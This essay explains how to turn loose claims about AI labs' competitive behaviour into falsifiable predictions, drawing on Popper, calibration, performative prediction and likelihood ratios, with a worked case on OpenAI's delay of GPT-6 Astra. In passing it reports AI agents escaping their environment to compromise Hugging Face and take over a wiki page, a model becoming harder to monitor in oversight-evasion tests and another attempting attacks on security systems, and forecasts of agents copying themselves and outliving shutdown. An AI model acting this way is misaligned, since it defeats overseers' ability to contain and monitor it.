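# Testing forecasts about AI labs against observable evidence

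## What it means to forecast a lab's behaviour

Forecasts about AI labs are predictions about the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as how soon they will release new models, how often those models will cause harm, and which customers will pay for them. Governments, investors and researchers plan around these forecasts, but many are worded so that no event could contradict them. One of the most common is that competition leads labs to release faster and accept more risk. This is a strategic claim, a general statement about how labs will act and why, and it usually includes no quantity or date.

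Both people inside the labs and outside critics make this claim. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

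The events of summer 2026 show how easily the claim can be made to fit any outcome. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time. Someone who believes the claim can call the release part of the race and the pause a result of earlier haste. If OpenAI had held Astra back for a year, they could have said it was letting a rival take the first risk.

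Economic theory supports that last answer, so it is not a dodge. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that choose when to deploy a risky AI system. Where the first mover gains an advantage, competition can push firms to deploy too early. But a firm may also wait, letting its rivals experiment first and learning from their results. If competition can produce both early and late deployment, neither alone is evidence against the bare claim that competition drives the labs. The claim could be made more precise by using the model's result that early deployment becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more similar, since an outsider can try to measure that similarity.

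### Which companies count

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (with its AI arm, Google DeepMind) are frontier labs by any definition. Kim (2025), in *The LLM arms race*, also counted Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Alibaba among the leaders setting the pace of releases. The group's membership changes over time. By July 2026, GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese startup Z.ai, performed in the same tier as the most expensive American models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A forecast about "the labs" therefore needs a list of names, fixed in advance. Otherwise the number of releases can rise because a company has joined the group, even if no company is releasing models faster.

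### Five kinds of statement about the future

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine forecasts, including one that US labs will officially launch products to help others defend against cyberattacks by frontier AI. The report's editors do not run those labs and will grade the forecast in 2027. A forecast becomes a prediction, in the strict sense, once it has a defined event or quantity, a deadline and a source for checking the outcome. Another of the nine, which reads in full "AGI 2027" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), does not meet this standard.

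A scenario is a story about how events might unfold, and its author may think most of its details unlikely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which follows a leading lab from 2025 to the arrival of superhuman AI. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They tried to get the large points right and filled in the rest with specific guesses, such as which goals an AI would acquire. He recalled giving that guess perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. He also explained that a scenario writer who picks the most likely option every month ends up with an unlikely, uneventful story. If some startling event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 per cent.

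Companies also set targets, which differ from forecasts in that the people who announce them then work to make them come true, and often decide whether they have. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, while allowing that the company might fail completely. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he also said "we think it is plausible". That is worded like a forecast, though "plausible" fits a 20 per cent chance about as well as an 80 per cent one. In September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal reached "according to our measurements". Altman had spoken of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, but the September announcement defined it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under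 human direction, with no hardware in the definition.

A public commitment is a promise about conduct, usually with a condition attached. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its promise to delay models that could pose catastrophic risk. The delay now holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios. This is not a forecast that Anthropic will delay, because the company may never face the condition, or may break its word. The condition also depends on what the company believes about its own lead, which outsiders cannot observe. The wording is still relevant to the competition claim because it describes how a rival's progress would release Anthropic from its promise to delay. It does not show whether a rival's progress has ever brought a launch forward.

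Financial guidance is a company's statement of the revenue, costs or spending it expects. Altman gave an informal version in November 2025, when he wrote on X that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Annualized revenue is the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Guidance is easier to check than the other kinds of company statement because it includes a number and a date. The speaker's motives may still affect the figure, since a listed company has reason to name one it can beat and a private company raising money has reason to name a high one.

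### Falsifiability, and the trouble with 70 per cent

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the standard account of what is wrong with a claim that fits everything. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have shown it to be wrong. Popper argued that no comparable observation could count against psychoanalysis. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who jumps in to save the child. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how psychoanalysis explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. The competition claim likewise explained both OpenAI's pause and OpenAI's release.

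Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his view that only observations made as such tests give a theory real support. He thought untestable ideas could still have value, and noted that Copernicus's sun-centred system made no refutable predictions until later astronomers found ways to test it. He also allowed repairs to a theory. If releases slow down when the competition claim implied they would speed up, its defender may say that a chip shortage held the labs back. That explanation is legitimate if it yields a new prediction, for instance that releases will pick up once new data centres open, but otherwise it only protects the claim from refutation.

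Critics answered that scientists rarely abandon a theory over one failed prediction, and that they are often right not to. Imre Lakatos pointed out that if astronomers had failed to find Neptune where Newton's laws predicted, they would have blamed the telescope or an unseen dust cloud before Newton's laws. Similarly, a prediction about a lab's releases depends on assumptions about chips, staff and regulation as well as on the competition claim, so a failed prediction weakens that claim but does not refute it.

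Popper was also sceptical about forecasting society. Astronomers can predict eclipses, he argued, because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and modern society is none of these. Science typically offers conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". The competition claim is a prediction of this kind (if a rival pulls ahead, a lab will ship sooner). Popper's argument shows that nobody can derive unconditional forecasts from laws of history. Forecasters who give probabilities do not claim to do that, so the argument does not show that unconditional forecasts are useless.

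Probabilistic forecasts are difficult to test, as Popper recognised. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance to a release before July and none happens, the forecast may still have been good, since events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on epidemic forecasting, notes that a single observation can hardly reveal whether a forecast was well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies. Under the test in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, about 20 per cent of the events given a probability of 0.20 should occur, about 30 per cent of those given 0.30, and so on.

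A good forecaster should expect to be wrong at a steady rate. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* calculates this rate for a yearly forecast of atmospheric carbon dioxide, whose range should miss the true value about 4 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one miss is about 21 per cent over five years and about 50 per cent over fifteen.

A set of forecasts can count against its author where a single one cannot. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 70 per cent each, the chance that three or fewer come true is about 1 per cent. Most people would take such a result to mean that the probabilities were wrong. Independence is a strong assumption in this field, though, because a new law or a serious accident could delay releases at every lab at once. Ten forecasts that fail for the same reason are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

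### Why behaviour is harder to forecast than capability

A capability forecast concerns what AI models will be able to do by some date, such as how they will score on a fixed test. Money and effort affect the result, but a lab can't simply decide that its next model will pass. Executives do choose the release date, and they can change it the week before. Capability is also an imperfect guide to releases. Axios reported that OpenAI already had a more powerful, unreleased model when it released Astra in September 2026.

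The people who make a lab's decisions can also read forecasts about them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative public forecast changes the activity it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount a reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s, which can be applied to a lab. Let *p* be the published probability of a release this quarter, and *R(p)* the actual probability once everyone has read the forecast. The forecast is right if *R(p) = p*. If *R* is continuous, at least one value of *p* must satisfy this equation, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal.

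Suppose that an expected release prompts regulators to ask questions, which makes the release less likely, so that the chance of release after a published forecast of *p* is *R(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p*. Without a forecast, the chance is about 90 per cent. Publishing a forecast of 90 per cent lowers it to 45 per cent and makes the forecaster look wrong, while a forecast of 60 per cent results in a chance of exactly 60 per cent.

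The chance of release may not change continuously with the published forecast. If regulators act only when the forecast reaches 50 per cent, and their action cuts the chance of release from 80 per cent to 20, no single forecast is correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still match outcomes on average by randomising. In this example, the forecaster would publish 49 per cent or 50 per cent on the toss of a coin, and releases would happen about half the time. Perdomo notes that forecasts of this kind can agree with outcomes while explaining none of their variation. The guarantee also needs many observations, because one term in his error bound shrinks only with the square root of their number. For twenty releases, at 95 per cent confidence, that term is still about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

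Forecasts can also help bring about what they describe. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how this happens in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Donors, journalists and political actors take a rising price as a sign of informed agreement and adjust their plans, which makes the outcome more likely. A lab might similarly hurry its own launch if market prices indicate that a rival is likely to launch next month, but the paper's evidence is limited to politics and does not cover model releases.

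The most practical difficulty is that labs control much of the evidence. OpenAI disclosed that after it restricted work on Astra on 7 August 2026, computing power for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2 per cent in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. Anyone tracking Astra alone would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though the total fell only slightly. Outsiders could measure neither until OpenAI published the figures. Companies do not publish everything, either. In the same week, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

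Independent evidence tends to be thin. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside safety testers say they now get days with a new model before its release, rather than the weeks they used to get. Their accounts bear directly on whether labs accept more risk, but the number of testers is unstated, and a lab could strengthen or weaken this evidence by publishing its testing schedules.

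### Who publishes forecasts about labs

The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its central company, OpenBrain, is fictional. The group explains in the text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it invented the company to avoid singling out a real lab.

*Situational Awareness* is a June 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI. He extrapolates growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to argue that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expects the US government to play a large role in what follows.

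The State of AI Report is a yearly review of the field, led by the investor Nathan Benaich. Each edition makes a handful of predictions for the following twelve months, and the next edition grades them.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, ran a survey around the start of 2025 about the state of AI at the end of that year. Participants gave numerical forecasts of test scores, the leading labs' revenue and public concern about AI.

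The forecasting platform Metaculus posts questions with rules for settling them, and combines its users' probabilities into a running community forecast. Prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet money, also produce forecasts. The price of a contract that pays out if an event occurs is a rough estimate of the event's probability.

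## How a general claim becomes a prediction that can fail

The competition claim lacks a quantity and a date. It also does not say what else might alter a launch, so its supporters have an easy excuse if it turns out wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, find the same weakness in the common prediction that, all else equal, some policy "might" lead to some outcome. All else is never equal outside a laboratory, so whoever made the prediction can always blame something that changed.

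A forecaster can turn such a claim into a prediction in ten steps:

1. State the mechanism.
2. Name a rival explanation.
3. Find a consequence on which the two differ.
4. Choose the variable and the companies.
5. Set a threshold from the base rate (how often such events have happened in comparable past periods).
6. Set a deadline.
7. Name the source that will settle the question, and a fallback.
8. Settle the edge cases in advance.
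9. Attach a probability.
10. Write down what result would change your mind.

### The steps applied to releases

According to the competition claim, a lab loses business every week it waits after a rival launches a better model, so its executives bring the next launch forward and cut short the tests that would have delayed it. Another explanation is that labs launch models when they finish training and testing them, at a pace that depends on chips and research. Both explanations fit a year in which releases speed up, because more chips would also make models ready sooner. Even an exact count of releases therefore can't distinguish between them.

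If competition determines launch dates, a lab that loses the lead should launch its next model sooner than it otherwise would have, whereas the rival's launch should make no difference if labs launch models when they are ready. The variable is therefore the number of days between OpenAI, Anthropic or Google losing first place and that company's next flagship launch.

"First place" also needs a fixed measure, such as the overall index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on "a major leaderboard", and named two leaderboards only as examples. Its editors counted the prediction as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached first place in a web development ranking, though they noted that this was not overall supremacy.

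A lab tends to lose first place when its model has been out for months and a successor is due anyway, so a quick launch afterwards may not be a response to losing the lead. The base rate should therefore come from earlier periods in which the lab's model was just as old but no rival had overtaken it. Suppose a new flagship followed within 60 days in 40 per cent of those periods, and a believer in the competition claim expects 70 per cent after a lab loses the lead. Over six independent cases, the chance of at least three quick launches is 93 per cent if the believer is right and 46 per cent if readiness explains everything. For at least four, the chances are 74 and 18 per cent, and for at least five they are 42 and 4 per cent. Four is the best threshold because it leaves the widest gap between the two probabilities.

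A badly chosen threshold can make a question worthless. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020, when a threshold between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting.

A deadline rules out what Tetlock and colleagues call the off-on-timing defence, in which a forecaster insists that the event will still happen eventually. For a prediction about 2027, the last case has to begin by 1 November to allow the full 60 days before the year ends.

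The index's published record and the labs' release notes can settle most cases. But Artificial Analysis might stop publishing the index or change its method, so the prediction needs a fallback. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council", a group of people who would use their judgement to settle questions that no source can answer.

*By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold Markets, is a good example of how to handle edge cases. The model could have a different name, provided OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting. The release had to be broad and either free or reasonably priced. Anonymous test versions and previews through Microsoft's cloud service did not count. The author could also update the criteria "to better match the spirit of the question",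 which helps when something unforeseen happens but also lets the author change the question after seeing some of the evidence.

The release prediction has to exclude launches that were announced before the lab lost the lead. If a lab has announced a launch for next week, a rival may hurry to release first. The lab that made the announcement then loses the lead and launches a few days later, as it had already planned.

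The probability of the prediction follows from the forecaster's confidence in the claim. Someone who gives the competition claim a 60 per cent chance of being true should give the prediction a probability of 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.18, or about 52 per cent.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, wanted prominent commentators to choose questions themselves and say beforehand how much each answer would change their minds. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster who is 60 per cent confident in the general claim should rise to about 86 per cent if the prediction succeeds and fall to about 32 per cent if it fails. Writing these figures down beforehand makes it harder to argue, after three quick launches out of six, that a fourth almost happened.

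### A bad draft and its repair

A first draft of the release prediction might read, "In 2027 the leading labs will respond to competition by rushing out new models." The forecaster could claim success after almost any launch that year, because the draft doesn't list the labs, give a release rate that counts as "rushing", or exclude minor updates from "new models". Testing whether the labs "respond" to competition would also require knowing their executives' motives.

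A repaired draft reads: "This prediction covers the first six occasions between 1 January and 1 November 2027 on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google loses sole first place on Artificial Analysis's overall index to another of the three. Occasions on which the lab that lost first place had already announced a launch date do not count. On at least four of the six, that lab will, within 60 days, put on general sale a model that scores higher on the index than any it has sold before. The index's published record and the labs' release notes determine the outcome, and three referees chosen before 2027 decide anything these leave open. If there are fewer than six occasions, the prediction is void. The estimated probability that the prediction is correct is 52 per cent."

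The revised prediction loses the word "rushing". Quick launches would fit the competition claim, but they would not show why executives chose those dates. If all three labs receive a new generation of chips in the same month, their launches will bunch together, and the prediction may come true for that reason alone. One check is to look at the lab in each case that neither gained nor lost first place. If it launches just as quickly, the chips are the more likely explanation.

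### Incidents and revenue

Testing the claim's second half, that labs accept more risk, requires a prediction about safety incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or escapes its developer's control. The revenue prediction tests an earlier step in the mechanism, the loss of customers. It covers sales through the API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The rates behind both thresholds are again assumptions, which a forecaster would replace with counted figures.

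| Step | Incidents | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Overtaken labs cut testing, so more faults reach users | API customers can switch models quickly, so an overtaken lab loses them first |
| Rival explanation | Wider use brings more incidents, however careful the labs are | Contracts, prices and habit keep customers in place |
| Where they differ | Whether hurried models cause more incidents than other models with similar use | Whether the API share of revenue falls after a lab loses first place |
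| Variable and companies | Incidents in a flagship's first 90 days, for six models launched within 60 days of losing first place and six others; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | API share of quarterly revenue; OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Threshold | Hurried models account for at least 8 of the first 12 incidents. Chance: 19% if the rates are equal, 63% if hurried models have double the rate | The share falls by over 2 points by the next quarter in at least 2 of the first 4 cases. Chance: 26% if such falls occur in a quarter of cases anyway, 69% if losing the lead raises that to half |
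| Deadline | Launches in 2027, incidents reported by 31 March 2028 | Quarters ending in 2027, figures published by 31 March 2028 |
| Source and fallback | The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue; then referees | Audited accounts; then company figures in a newspaper chosen beforehand |
| Edge cases | One fault that harms many people counts once | Sales through cloud resellers count as API sales |
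| Probability, starting from 60% confidence | 46% | 52% |
| New confidence after success or failure | 83% or 41% | 80% or 39% |

Both predictions are void if too few cases occur. The incident prediction is harder to test, because a forecaster must compare hurried and unhurried models with similar numbers of users, and labs do not publish usage in a common form. If the release prediction succeeded and the revenue prediction failed, labs would be reacting to one another, but the pressure would have to come from somewhere other than departing API customers, perhaps from investors or staff.

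### The clairvoyance test

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, proposed a check on wording called the clarity test. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), he explained that it makes sure "we know what we are talking about". A question passes if an imagined clairvoyant, who can read every future newspaper and every instrument but has no judgement, could say whether the event happened without asking what any word means. Tetlock uses the same standard for forecasting tournaments and calls it the clairvoyance test.

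Two of the State of AI Report's open forecasts for 2027 show what the test catches. One is that a deployed agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, "copies itself outside its environment" and then "operates after its original instance is shut down". The other is that an "AI-led cyberattack" on a leading lab "steals the complete weights of a closed frontier model". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

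| Forecast | Words to define | What the clairvoyant would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying agent | deployed | On sale to customers, or also in use inside a lab? |
| | copies itself | The weights, or only the program that calls the model over the internet? |
| | outside its environment | Beyond a test area, a customer's account or the company's network? |
| | operates | For how long, and doing what? |
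| | shut down | By someone trying to stop it, or because its task had ended? |
| Stolen weights | AI-led | Does it count if a person chose the target and an AI did the rest? |
| | cyberattack, steals | Does it count if an employee copies the file with an AI's help? |
| | complete | Does a compressed copy count? |
| | closed frontier model | How close to the top, on which ranking and on what date? |
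| | leading AI lab | Which companies, and do their cloud providers' servers count? |

State of AI Report publishes a separate analysis of its forecasts, which is the natural place for such definitions, but it also invites readers to vote on the one-line versions. Voters may therefore interpret the same forecast differently. For example, a customer might ask a coding agent to move itself to a cheaper server, then switch off the old one. The agent would have copied itself and continued to run, but this is not what people worried about runaway AI have in mind.

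*Best practices for question writing* calls such cases spurious resolutions. One of its examples, adapted from a real tournament question, is about a deadly incident in the South China Sea, and a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted. Requiring that no human told the agent to copy itself would help fix the agent forecast. A related question in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) counts self-copying as one of several kinds of power-seeking, and resolves yes only if developers have to try to disable or destroy the AI, with a cost threshold of $5 million.

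A clearly worded question may still be impossible to settle. The clairvoyant would know about a secret theft of a lab's model weights, but the report's editors would not. They could require public confirmation by the lab or a government, but the forecast would then partly concern whether the lab admits the theft.

People with strong views on a subject can misread even a precise question. Tetlock describes a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters treated it as a question about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The better ones listed the ways polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find it. People who dislike an AI lab could similarly read a question about its launch dates as one about its character.

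State of AI Report's own standard for a forecast is a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but whoever grades the forecast must still decide what its ordinary words mean. In 2018 the report predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion of AI "without major alternatives appearing". It graded this prediction partly right, commenting "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

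### Easy questions and important ones

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be of little use. Whether OpenAI will release a model before 1 March is easy to settle, but either answer could be explained by competition or by the model's readiness. Governments would rather know whether labs are taking risks they shouldn't, which release notes can't settle. Tetlock calls this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Warren Hatch, who runs the forecasting company Good Judgment, gives a business example in Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. Executives wanted to know what market conditions would be like after the pandemic. Forecasters could answer a question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022, but the answer might not help an executive much.

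Forecasters can also do well on narrow questions by knowing about something other than the claim being tested. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about how efficiently the best AI player of the computer game Dota 2 would learn in 2020. Forecasters could answer it by guessing whether OpenAI would decide to build a new player, without any view on the underlying research. Similarly, someone who follows launch rumours closely could do well on the release prediction without understanding competition. The result would still be evidence about the claim, but the forecaster's accuracy would be only weak evidence that they understood it.

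Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend mixing questions that are easy to settle but of doubtful relevance with questions that are plainly relevant but hard to settle. Experts can help settle the second kind. Tetlock describes a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to ask forecasters whether a panel of specialists would judge, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. A panel of safety researchers could similarly judge whether labs took more risks in 2027 than in 2026. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, so the choice of members could decide the result. Karger and colleagues treat such measures as a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce error or help predict objective outcomes.

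### Conditional predictions and sets of questions

The release prediction is conditional, like the claim it tests, so if the leader never changes, the forecaster learns nothing. Metaculus asks some conditional questions in pairs. For example, forecasters give the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, first assuming that some earlier warning event happens and then assuming it doesn't. The gap between the two answers measures how much the event would change their forecast, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the event causes the outcome.

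McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used such questions to find out which near-term events would be most informative about that long-term risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) for about an hour each. Each interviewee built a conditional tree, a diagram of events that each make the final outcome more or less likely by a stated factor. The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions and considered how each could come out "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their estimate of the long-term risk.

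The researchers ranked questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects their belief to change after learning the answer. A simple version multiplies the size of the change after each possible answer by the probability of that answer, then adds the two results. For the forecaster who is 60 per cent confident in the competition claim, the expected change from the release prediction is about 27 percentage points. A leaked memo in which a lab admits it skipped safety tests to beat a rival might raise that confidence to 90 per cent. But if the forecaster thinks such a leak has only a 2 per cent chance, the expected change is about one point.

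Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Answering even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, would have removed only about 6 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Only eight people rated the questions, often spending under a minute on each, and they were predicting how their own views would change. The method is also laborious, though automation may help. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and settle them several months later.

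People on different sides of a debate may find different questions informative. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, while the questions most informative to worried participants tended to concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. This shows whether the two people disagree about the facts or about what the facts would imply.

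Tetlock's question clusters are simpler than trees. A cluster is a set of narrow questions that each bear on one broad question, with no assumption about which event comes first. To judge whether China was becoming more aggressive, he would ask about naval clashes, fishing rights and defence spending. Karger and colleagues want each question in a cluster to correlate strongly with the broad outcome and weakly with the other questions. The release, incident and revenue predictions form a small cluster on the competition claim. They measure different things, but all depend on a lab losing first place, so one year without a change of leader could void all three.

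A cluster of questions can also reflect the bias of whoever writes it. To address this, Tetlock proposes that two opposing camps each write ten or twenty questions and answer both sets. A camp wins clearly if it does better on its opponents' questions as well as its own. He concedes that famous commentators have little reason to take part, since their admirers already expect them to win.

The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a deeper objection with Tetlock. She said that each event in a cluster might have its own local cause, and that a country could do everything on the list without becoming more aggressive in any way that mattered. Tetlock agreed that a cluster does not necessarily establish the broad claim, but replied that it shifts the probabilities in a debate one way or the other, and that the questions measure somewhat distinct things.

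This reply is sound as long as each event is more likely if the claim is true than if the rival claim is. It does not help with behaviour that no question in the cluster covers. All three predictions about labs concern models sold to the public. A lab could hold back its public launches while taking greater risks with models it uses only internally, and the whole cluster might then count against a true claim.

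## How strongly an observation bears on a claim

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if the claim is true by its probability if a rival claim is true. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is irrelevant.

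To update a belief, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the ratio:

*odds after = odds before × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)*

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50 per cent) on the competition claim and then sees the labs releasing models faster. The forecaster thinks this was 90 per cent likely if the claim is true and 70 per cent likely if it is false, because better chips would also speed up releases. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises belief in the claim to only 56 per cent. A forecaster who asks only whether the claim predicted the event can easily overrate this kind of evidence.

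Suppose a lab releases a model in breach of its own safety rule. The forecaster thinks this had a 30 per cent chance if the competition claim is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio is 6, so even odds become 6 to 1, and belief in the claim rises to 86 per cent. The breach was unlikely even if the claim is true, but it is still strong evidence because a lab under no pressure would be much less likely to commit one.

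Events that fail to happen also count as evidence. The probability that releases do not speed up is 10 per cent if the competition claim is true and 30 per cent if it is false, so observing this lowers belief in the claim from 50 to 25 per cent. The probability that no lab breaks its rule is 70 per cent if the claim is true and 95 per cent if it is false, so observing that lowers belief only to 42 per cent. Release cadence is therefore better at undermining the claim than at supporting it, while the reverse is true of breaches.

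All these probabilities are judgements, and the small ones need the most care. If labs under no pressure break their rules 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, a breach raises belief to 75 per cent instead of 86. If they break them 15 per cent of the time, a breach raises belief to only 67 per cent.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a breach. In July 2023 Google and other companies pledged at the White House to publish safety reports on all major public models more powerful than the best then available. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. That broke the promise to publish, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, and a company with no rivals might also publish a report late. A forecaster who started at 50 per cent on the competition claim, and thought the omission twice as likely if the claim were true than if it were false, would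 move to 67 per cent.

A lab can avoid a breach by changing the rule first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Anthropic broke no rule, but it gave its rivals' conduct as a reason for the change, which is arguably better evidence for the competition claim than many breaches would be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject recommendations on safeguards from an internal group of safety advisers. A prediction about breaches should therefore specify which version of the rules applies and whether overruling the advisers counts as a breach.

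### OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, its next flagship model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The company's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if there are no plans to release it. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. It released the model 27 days after the announcement.

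The delay seems to count against the competition claim, since a lab in a race would want to sell its best model. At the least, OpenAI kept its own rule when doing so was inconvenient. Using the figures above, the delay lowers belief in the claim from 50 to 42 per cent.

But OpenAI also decided that the rule applied. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which argues for a public registry of AI capabilities, points out that OpenAI both sets the "Critical" threshold and assesses its own models against it. A lab in a hurry could have rated Astra only "High", as OpenAI had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a lab driven by competition had a 40 per cent chance of declaring the problem and delaying, and a lab that launches when its models are ready had an 80 per cent chance. The ratio is then one half, and belief that the lab is driven by competition falls to 33 per cent.

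OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to delay. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called July's attack on Hugging Face embarrassing for the company, and another accident could have driven customers away. The Trump administration was preparing a process for evaluating models before release and briefed selected companies on it in the week of OpenAI's announcement. According to a White House official quoted by Axios, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay. Showing restraint then might have won it lighter rules. If these motives raise from 40 to 60 per cent the chance that a competition-driven lab would delay, and the other figure stays at 80, belief in the claim falls only to 43 per cent.

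Sacrifices that customers could not see are better evidence of caution. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of that kind, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). New monitoring also added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. A company worried only about appearances could have postponed the launch and kept training at full speed. But other models took up most of the computing power that Astra-class models lost, so the restrictions may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seemed. OpenAI also had not announced a release date, so outsiders don't know how much of the 27 days it would have needed anyway.

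The way the delay ended gives some support to the competition claim. Constellation Research noted that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, and Astra came out in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google. But so many labs release models so often that the shared launch week could easily be a coincidence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. OpenAI released it anyway. In its defence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

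### Indicators with a shared cause

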